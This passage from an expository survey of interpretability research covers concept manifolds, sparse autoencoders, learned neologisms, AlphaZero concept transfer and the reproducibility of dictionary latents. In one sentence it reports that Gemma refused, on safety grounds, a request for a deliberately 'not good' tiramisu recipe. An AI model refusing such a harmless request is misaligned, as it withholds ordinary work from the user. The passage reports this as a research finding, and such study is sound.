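Researchers disagree about what the symbol-like structure found in networks shows. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind don't need symbols. They argue that networks with no built-in symbols now perform best in language, mathematics and programming, so symbolic descriptions are at most a useful approximation. McCoy and colleagues reply that symbols can be present without being built in, and that editing them changes what the network does. An eliminativist could answer that the tasks tested have such simple rules that an approximate description should work well on them, but may fail on ordinary language.

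Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it is one at a more detailed level of description. They would expect the results of the edits and the tests on unseen pairs. Yang and colleagues also think their results support the claim that human-like reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but not the claim that this processing has to be innate.

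McCoy and colleagues defend a third position, limitivism, the view Smolensky proposed in 1988 that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. They point out that edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time, whereas edits to a perfect symbol system would always work. This is weak evidence against implementationalism, because the errors could come from the fitted vectors instead of the model. The decoder was also more accurate with rebuilt activations (0.96) than with the model's own (0.71). This is better evidence, since it suggests that the model's own activations are an imperfect version of a more regular structure.

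Limitivism is harder to test than the other two because its defenders have not said which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues mention more training, larger networks, greater numerical precision and less noise as possibilities. Each leads to a different prediction. For example, if the limit is more training, a single model's activations should fit the equation more closely as it trains.

The readings also differ over deviations from perfect symbols. An implementationalist would treat them as faults, but McCoy and colleagues think they may help a network combine strict rules with statistical judgments, perhaps through graded blends of fillers like those in Smolensky's gradient symbols. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover information about particular words could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

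## The view that the structure is continuous rather than discrete

To describe a model's vocabulary as a list of items or a set of filler-role bindings is to assume that it consists of separate units, but some concepts don't divide that way. Temperature, for example, has no natural number of values. A list containing "cold", "mild" and "hot" may describe three points in the range accurately, but it leaves out that mild lies between the other two. On the continuous view, the basic unit is a concept manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept varies continuously.

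### The days of the week on a circle

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one respect. For example, 420 sentences gave a time and a day of the week, 150 gave a temperature in Fahrenheit, and 199 gave a year. For each sentence they recorded the last token's activation at layer 19, a vector of 4,096 numbers. They applied principal component analysis to these vectors, which finds the few directions along which they vary most.

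The days of the week formed a circle, in order. Temperatures and ages each formed a line, and years formed a helix. About 900 colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue changing around it. Other teams had already reported similar shapes. For example, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve whose ends don't meet.

Bhalla and colleagues cite research by Karkada and colleagues that traces such shapes to symmetries in the statistics of text, so a model can learn that weeks repeat without being told. Monday is related to Tuesday much as Tuesday is to Wednesday, and Monday follows Sunday. A circle preserves these relations, which a list of seven unrelated items would lose.

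The shapes could still be by-products that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 intervals and found the average activation in each. They then moved one sentence's activation in small steps along the straight lines between neighbouring averages. For temperature, the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and predictably as the activation moved.

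The smoothness is weak evidence, because a model's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations, so almost any series of small steps would change them gradually. The stronger evidence is that position on the curve predicted the changes. However, the researchers chose the concepts and wrote sentences to vary them, so this part of the work depends on human categories as much as a supervised probe does. They also admit that they use the word "manifold" partly in hope, since whether activations meet the strict mathematical definition is still an open question.

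### Spanning a curve or tiling it

The continuous view doesn't have to abandon the idea that an activation is a sum. Bhalla and colleagues analyse the following version of it:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

The sum runs over the few manifolds relevant to an input. Each mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ converts this position into a vector in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, a position is just a strength, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the formula because they can analyse it exactly, and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

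A sparse autoencoder learns only straight directions, but it can still rebuild a circle, because a circle lies in a flat plane and two directions span a plane. In their definition, an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it:

‖x − Σᵢ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold

Here dᵢ is the direction of a latent in the group, zᵢ(x) is its strength on x, and ε is the largest error allowed. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For example, the limit for a circle is two latents because it occupies two dimensions, even though a single angle fixes a position on it.

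Suppose that the days lie on a circle of radius 1, and that latents A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder also adds a fixed offset of (−1, −1) to every reconstruction. The strengths are then:

| Day | Position | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.78 | 1.97 |
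| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 1.62 | 0.22 |

The two strengths together identify the day, but neither latent alone stands for anything a person would name, since A is equally strong on Tuesday and Sunday.

Alternatively, the autoencoder could use seven latents, each pointing at one day. On Monday, only the Monday latent would be active, with a strength of 1. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the latents for both days would have a strength of about 0.55. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, because each latent covers one region of the manifold. Place cells in the hippocampus are similar, in that each fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

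Tiling makes each latent easy to label, but the labels do not show that the days form a circle. Tiling can also incur a smaller penalty on total strength. In this example, the penalty for Monday is 1 with tiling and 3 with latents A and B.

Tiling can take two forms. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold into nearly separate regions, as with the seven days. In dilution, several overlapping latents are active at each point, and the whole group often contains about ten times as many latents as the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Dilution is the bigger problem for interpretation because the latents match neither a small set of axes nor a clean division into regions.

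Bhalla and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder with a low reconstruction error captures a manifold that occupies k dimensions. The dictionary must already contain k latents that span the right space, and its directions must be dissimilar enough that the dot product of any two is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. But the proof assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the strengths, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained encoder will succeed.

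### What trained autoencoders do

To see which of these happens in practice, the researchers first made artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was a 128-dimensional sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data, varying the number active at a time from 3 to 25. They then measured how well each manifold could be rebuilt from about as many latents as it has dimensions.

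Capture was best with about four active latents. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with many more. Even the best setting probably didn't achieve full capture, because four latents are too few to span four manifolds that mostly occupy two or more dimensions each.

For Llama, they trained 25 autoencoders of five designs on 500 million tokens, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The reconstruction kept improving until the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies, then levelled off. The autoencoders had therefore diluted the manifolds instead of capturing them.

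Dilution also helps explain why amplifying one latent is often a poor way to change a model's behaviour. In the tiled week, adding 1 to the Tuesday latent while the model is representing Monday gives (1.62, 0.78). This point is 1.8 from the centre, while every real day is 1 from it, so the model receives an activation that doesn't correspond to any day.

The latents for years are weaker evidence against the list view. Some were active every ten years and so tracked the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. People also write years with separate digits, so a defender of the list view could describe these latents as a small set of symbols that combine. The same activations form a helix, and both descriptions may be accurate.

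### Finding manifolds without choosing the concept

If several latents share a manifold, a researcher needs to find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, then fit the probability of each combination:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

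The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active. After allowing for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Jᵢⱼ should be positive between latents that capture a manifold, negative between latents that shatter it, and a mixture of both under dilution. An algorithm then groups latents with strong connections of either sign.

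In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these connections separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity between the latents' directions did not. In a full dictionary for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

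This brings the continuous view closer to a vocabulary without human labels, because no one had to propose measurement error in advance, although a person still had to recognise what the group represented. The researchers describe the method as a workaround, because the groups can be only as clear as the tiling allows. They would prefer extraction methods that look for manifolds directly.

### When the strength carries the information

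The Ising model forms groups by treating latents as either on or off, which would not distinguish the days in the earlier table. Both latents have a positive strength on all seven days, so they are always on, and the days differ only in how strong the latents are.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) found a latent of this kind in a small transformer trained to copy an ordered pair of inputs. Earlier research had found that the transformer represents the order of the inputs by the relative magnitudes of their features, with no separate feature for order. For example, if A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), the transformer might store "A B" as (0.7, 0.3) and "B A" as (0.3, 0.7). These weights serve the same function as roles in a tensor product.

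In one of the autoencoders trained on this network, the strength of a single latent tracked how much more the network attended to the first input than to the second. The correlation was 0.807, while 98% of the latents had correlations between −0.004 and 0.004. Rescaling this latent made the network swap the order in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. Rescaling a strength of zero has no effect, so the latent must have been active for about 64% of outputs (49.8/77.8).

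If the order of "A B" and "B A" is encoded in how strongly latents activate, the same latents could be active for both. Someone who recorded only which latents were active could then wrongly conclude that the network had lost the order. A codebook would need a separate code for each ordering because its codes have no strengths.

The rescaling shows that the network uses the latent's value, not just its presence. But this is a toy network with one task, and the figures come from one autoencoder. A long sentence would be harder to encode this way, since the network would have to distinguish many different strengths.

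### Meaning as a place among other meanings

A continuous space also suggests a different account of what gives an item its meaning. According to meaning holism, expressions get their meaning from their relations to other expressions, while according to atomism, each has its meaning independently of the rest. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that the way language models represent words fits holism. A word's coordinates mean nothing by themselves, but words with similar meanings are close together.

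Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists can't explain what it is for two systems to give a word similar meanings. Two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, and nothing determines which space is right. Grindrod and two co-authors reply that two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this account, a word's meaning is its place in a network of similarities, and the coordinates are only one way of recording the network.

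Sparse autoencoders seem to count against this view, because they suggest that meanings are built from parts. The meaning of "king" might consist of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* from the meaning of "lion" and add *cuddly*. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view.

Latents that add up to an activation are not necessarily parts of its meaning. Grindrod compares them to strips of paper. If someone prints every English word on its own sheet and cuts each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips will be interchangeable and can be rearranged to make other words. The words share these strips, but the strips are not parts of their meanings. People can interpret latents but not the strips, which is some evidence for the feature composition view.

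Grindrod also revives an argument of Fodor's. If *colour* is part of the meaning of "red", taking it away should leave a remainder. But anything that picks out red already picks out a colour, so either the remainder is not a possible meaning or *colour* was redundant. The problem is worse if features come in degrees, because it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much *royal*. Grindrod does not endorse any solution.

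Actual latents provide stronger evidence against the feature composition view. In Anthropic's one-layer model, four latents were noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about "growing grim". One responds to forms of "grow" and was at 45% of its maximum strength. The other three were at 8–15% of theirs, and respond to words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The first latent supplies most of the meaning, so the others add little.

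A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 included ones for salt, air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are too specific to be basic elements of other meanings. Larger dictionaries can make latents even more specific. A small dictionary might have five latents, for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn a latent for each of the six combinations, such as *blue square*, and activate only one.

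Grindrod concludes that latents are further points in the same network of similarities as words, not something more basic, so holism still holds. But the network must have a countable number of points, and in a continuous space there is always another direction between any two latents. Grindrod replies that our intuitions about meaning suggest the space is at least partly discrete, since we would not expect to find a meaningful item halfway between salt and air conditioning.

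That is convincing about salt but not about temperature, since 65 degrees lies between 60 and 70 and has just as definite a meaning. Grindrod accepts that some meanings, such as that of "tall", seem continuous. A network could include temperature as a single point with positions inside it, which is close to treating a manifold as the unit. Holism by itself therefore doesn't support the continuous view, because the units of a discrete network can also get their meanings from one another.

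### Grammar as the discrete case

The continuous view is least convincing for grammar, where the choice between "is" and "are" usually has no intermediate option. Boleda argues that models combine continuous and near-discrete coding, and that much of their knowledge of word forms and syntax is near-discrete. She counts a mechanism as near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in a way people can interpret.

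Besides the neuron that changes French tense, Bau and colleagues found one that changes gender in Spanish, turning "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados". In BERT, an attention head links possessives to their nouns, such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant". Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that one circuit (a set of connected components) in a Gemma model handles subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

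Wang and colleagues traced a longer procedure in GPT-2 small. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others prevent the model from copying it, and a third group copies the remaining name. The activations are continuous, but a short list of discrete steps describes what the heads do.

Boleda argues that a network could spread all of this across many neurons but does not do so for some parts of grammar. She acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. About 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated properties. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads partly took over. Durrani and colleagues found far fewer neurons for function words, such as determiners, than for nouns and verbs, which may be encoded across more neurons.

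Her definition mainly concerns how localised and interpretable a mechanism is, not whether its values are discrete. Two neurons that represent the days of the week as a circle could meet it, even though the circle is continuous. She also admits the definition is fuzzy. Many of the studies set out to find small parts with a single function, which biases the research towards discrete mechanisms. Even so, the examples show that manifolds are not the best description of everything a model learns.

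### Discrete concepts with graded evidence

Another way to reconcile the two views is to say that the concepts are discrete and the evidence for them is continuous. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define a concept as a variable with a limited number of values, each of which people can interpret. Tense, for example, might have the values past and present. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the activation from which a model predicts the next token is approximately

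f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(zₗ | x)] + b

Here x is the text so far, and p(zᵢ | x) is the probability of each value of concept i given that text. The square brackets stack the logarithms of these probabilities into one column. A is a table of weights that mixes them, and b is a constant vector.

If a text makes past tense 90% likely and present tense 10% likely, the logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. If both are equally likely, each is −0.69. Because these values vary with confidence, rather than with intensity or degree of membership, the activation can move gradually as evidence accumulates, even though the tense is always either past or present.

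The proof assumes that discrete concepts generate the text, so it can't show that they do. It also requires three conditions:

- **Diversity.** There are enough possible next tokens, with sufficiently different output vectors, to cover every dimension of the activation.
- **Informational sufficiency.** The text so far almost completely determines the value of every concept.
- **Regularity.** The probabilities of the concepts change very little from one next token to another.

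Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild but acknowledge they may not hold exactly. The regularity condition seems demanding for tokens such as "is" and "was", which differ in tense. Informational sufficiency is in tension with the theory's purpose, because the approximation is best when the text leaves almost no doubt about any concept, and then there is little graded evidence left to explain.

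To recover the probabilities, they train a modified sparse autoencoder without labels. An ordinary autoencoder treats zero as the absence of an item, but the logarithm of a probability is zero when the value is certain. They therefore remove the ReLU and apply the sparsity penalty after a roughly exponential function, which turns logarithms back into something like probabilities.

They tested the method on 27 counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ in one concept. They estimated the log-probabilities using classifiers trained with labels. Across several small models, the best version of the method correlated with these estimates at about 0.70–0.80, versus about 0.60–0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The test suits the new method, which is designed to recover log-probabilities. On 113 classification datasets, the method often did better, but the differences were not statistically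 significant.

This theory still has trouble with temperature, which it has to divide into an arbitrary number of values. It fits the days of the week more easily. If a text about Tuesday leaves slightly more probability for Monday and Wednesday than for Friday, neighbouring days will have similar activations, and seven discrete values could produce a circle. Bhalla and colleagues themselves cite evidence from Karkada and colleagues that these shapes reflect uncertainty about which value a concept takes.

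Sentences that state the day clearly but vary the time could help show whether positions between days represent uncertainty about the day or continuous time. If they represent uncertainty, the activations should stay close to seven points, one for each day, whatever the time. If they represent continuous time, activations for late Monday night should be closer to Tuesday's than those for Monday morning are.

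## The view that a model's concepts may have no human word

Days of the week, temperature and tense are convenient to study because people already have words for them. A model might also use concepts that nobody has named, and researchers who start from a list of familiar concepts would miss these. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators could not interpret some groups of BERT activations. These groups may be unnamed concepts or accidents of the clustering algorithm.

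### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts, because people and machines divide up the world differently. They think some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even the shared ones to differ on close inspection.

The claim that a model can have concepts with no human word is empirical, but its proponents assume it instead of testing it. Their main example is from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and proponents suggest that it reflected a pattern people had never recognised. But a program can also find a surprising move by calculating further ahead with familiar concepts.

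Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in existing words might capture any machine concept, but they think such descriptions are too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their position is therefore less radical than their paper's title suggests, because they argue only that people lack short words for these concepts. Whether such words would help people understand or control models is a separate empirical question.

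People who hold this view also think that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to assume that the unit responds to exactly what people mean by sentiment. A new name would make that assumption less likely, but someone would still have to find out how the network's concept differs from the human one.

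A critic might reply that models share more concepts with people as they improve, so the remaining gap may close by itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that meaningless changes to a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, and that systems that outperform people will widen the gap. The second answer assumes that better performance requires different concepts, which is what the critic disputes.

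Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand how it works. Critics who might prefer a complete map of a model's items and circuits could face the same problem. The example is also a reasonable warning for defenders of the list view, since a complete list could be just as hard to understand.

### Teaching a model a new word

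Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The method changes only one of these vectors:

1. The researchers add a token to the model's list. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "single".
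2. They add a request containing the token to ordinary questions. If "blick" stands for the new token, the request is "Give me a blick answer".
3. They pair each question with one response that shows the intended concept and another that is typical of the model.
4. An algorithm adjusts the new embedding to make the first response more probable, both in itself and relative to the second. All the model's other numbers stay fixed.

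The model therefore behaves exactly as before on any text without the new word. When the word does appear, the model can use only the processing it already had.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for each of seven concepts, using 2,100 examples per word, and tested it on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

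gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. They worked about as well as the examples for everything except long answers, where the new word closed only 36%.

### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma could often describe the new words, even though the training examples never defined them. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. One word was trained to elicit wrong answers, and Gemma described the resulting answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

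A model can also invent a plausible description, so they tested the descriptions by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's description of it, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They tried single-word synonyms as well as longer descriptions, which a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The results, as percentages of the gap closed, were:

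| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| **Average** | **92** | **83** | **39** |

The long descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves. But the score measures the size of an effect, not whether a description is accurate. For example, the description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. That would make answers wrong, but in a cruder way than giving a false date would.

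The synonyms did much worse, perhaps partly because of the starting embeddings. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both began as copies of "single". Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique", "unrivaled", "solitary" and "lone", all close to "single". The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". These lists may reflect the starting word more than anything the model learned in training.

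### Synonyms that only models recognise

In an informal experiment with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" among the word's synonyms. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap (27.1/41.7). In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4.

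Hewitt and colleagues call such cases machine-only synonyms, meaning words that people see as unrelated but that affect a model in similar ways. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post summarising the research, reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" therefore describes the new word better than the obvious English phrase does.

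Asking for "a record answer" did not change the number of sentences, which suggests that the strangeness of the request alone doesn't explain the shorter answers. The result with Gemini is less impressive than it looks, because Google makes both models and may train them in similar ways. The example also doesn't reveal an unfamiliar concept, since people know what a terse answer is and only the word "lack" producing one is surprising.

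In most of these experiments, people chose the concept and supplied examples of it, so success does not show that models have concepts people lack. One partial exception is a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. With this word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can use the word to ask for such answers without learning what the answers have in common.

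Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier trained a word on Gemma's judgments of quality, using the answers to each question that it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The training included no examples of the word negated. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. People can learn something about the model's standard of quality from these results, but the difference in ratings is small.

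### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A more direct test is to extract a concept without deciding in advance what it is, then see whether people can learn it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on AlphaZero, which is a chess program, not a language model. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so it had more opportunity than a language model to develop unfamiliar concepts.

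AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation at step t of the chosen continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a worse one. Suppose the activations are (2, 5) and then (3, 1) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 6) and then (2, 4) in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the chosen continuation a higher value at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 2. The algorithm favours directions with few nonzero entries and doesn't require anyone to label positions at any stage. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

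To find the useful directions, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, then tested whether it chose the right move in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required each direction to be easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that meets the second requirement is unusual in recorded human play, but people may still know it.

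Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study with three phases. Each first attempted 12 to 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or explanations for the concepts. The number of puzzles each solved was:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
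|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% after. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to trade its queen for two less valuable pieces. Players already know each of these ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two after. Schut and colleagues admit that what unites the puzzles is not immediately clear, and that their description may be incomplete.

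The researchers present the study as a proof of concept because it involved so few players. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general rather than these particular concepts. Testing them on concepts they had not studied would help separate the two explanations. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions than from examples of a concept.

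The results support the premise that a machine can have unfamiliar concepts that people can learn. But the grandmasters learned from examples, without a new word, so teaching a concept does not always require naming it. A name might still help them discuss it afterwards.

### How far the concepts resemble human ones

Even AlphaZero seems to share many concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. An unsupervised method also found several patterns in the activations that people could interpret.

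In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Those layers may instead store the same concepts in a different form, as the Othello network did with the colours of the pieces.

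Language models are more likely than chess programs to share human concepts, because they learn from human writing. Researchers asked language models to infer concepts from descriptions, with information about other concepts as context. The models' representations converged on largely the same structure whatever the context, and models whose representations were closer to that structure did better on understanding and reasoning tasks. The representations also predicted human judgments and closely matched patterns of brain activity.

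*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) found that models' broad categories largely match people's, but the match is weaker within categories, where models do not capture well how typical each item is. This fits Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's expectation that even shared concepts would differ on close inspection.

These comparisons count against the idea that most of a model's concepts are alien to people. They are less informative about whether some concepts are, because they start from concepts people already have. A model could match people on every familiar category and also use others the researchers never thought to test.

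### What a model can put into words

Some of what a model represents may be unavailable for it to report, even when people do have a word for it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate

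J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at that layer, and h_final is the model's final vector for the same token or a later one. J is a table of numbers that records how a small change in h affects h_final, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens then scores every token in the model's list:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's table for turning a final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging identifies which tokens an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect in a single text. It also gives every token its own direction at each layer. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once.

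To measure how much of a concept the model can report, the researchers split the concept's vector into a sum of up to 16 token directions and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the sum in the item's vector with the sum from another item's vector, the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in only 5% of trials.

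The reportable part also affects reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model predicted "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the prediction to "6".

The model used line length in two tasks but put it into a reportable form only when a question required it. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

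When a model is asked about its own concepts, as in self-verbalization, its answers may leave out information that it uses. That information may still have a human word. People can describe the length of a line, for example, and many of the sparse autoencoder latents outside the reportable part represent syntax, which linguists have names for. The lens is also a poor tool for finding concepts without a word, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token. Even a familiar concept can be hard to identify with the basic lens if its name takes several tokens.

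## Whether the items belong to the model or to the extraction method

Even an item that is easy to name may be an artifact of the extraction method. If a vocabulary belongs to the model, its items should reappear when researchers rerun the method, change the dictionary size or use another method. They should not appear when the method is applied to a network with no vocabulary to find, such as an untrained one.

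Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. Each latent has a direction, and researchers can compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

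The latents in a dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents once by their encoder directions, which determine when each latent is active, and once by their decoder directions, which determine what each adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

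Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained a single autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt this latent. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent reappeared in a second model, but that is little evidence about the typical latent.

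The overlap was also lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more latents active at once, and higher after longer training. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active, overlapped less between runs than the older kind, which penalises the latents' total activation. These differences help explain why earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier estimates of over 90% overlap came from smaller dictionaries of the older kind.

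A shared random seed can also create agreement between autoencoders. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma 2 collection, so latents from neighbouring layers may match partly because their autoencoders had the same starting point.

### Which latents reappear

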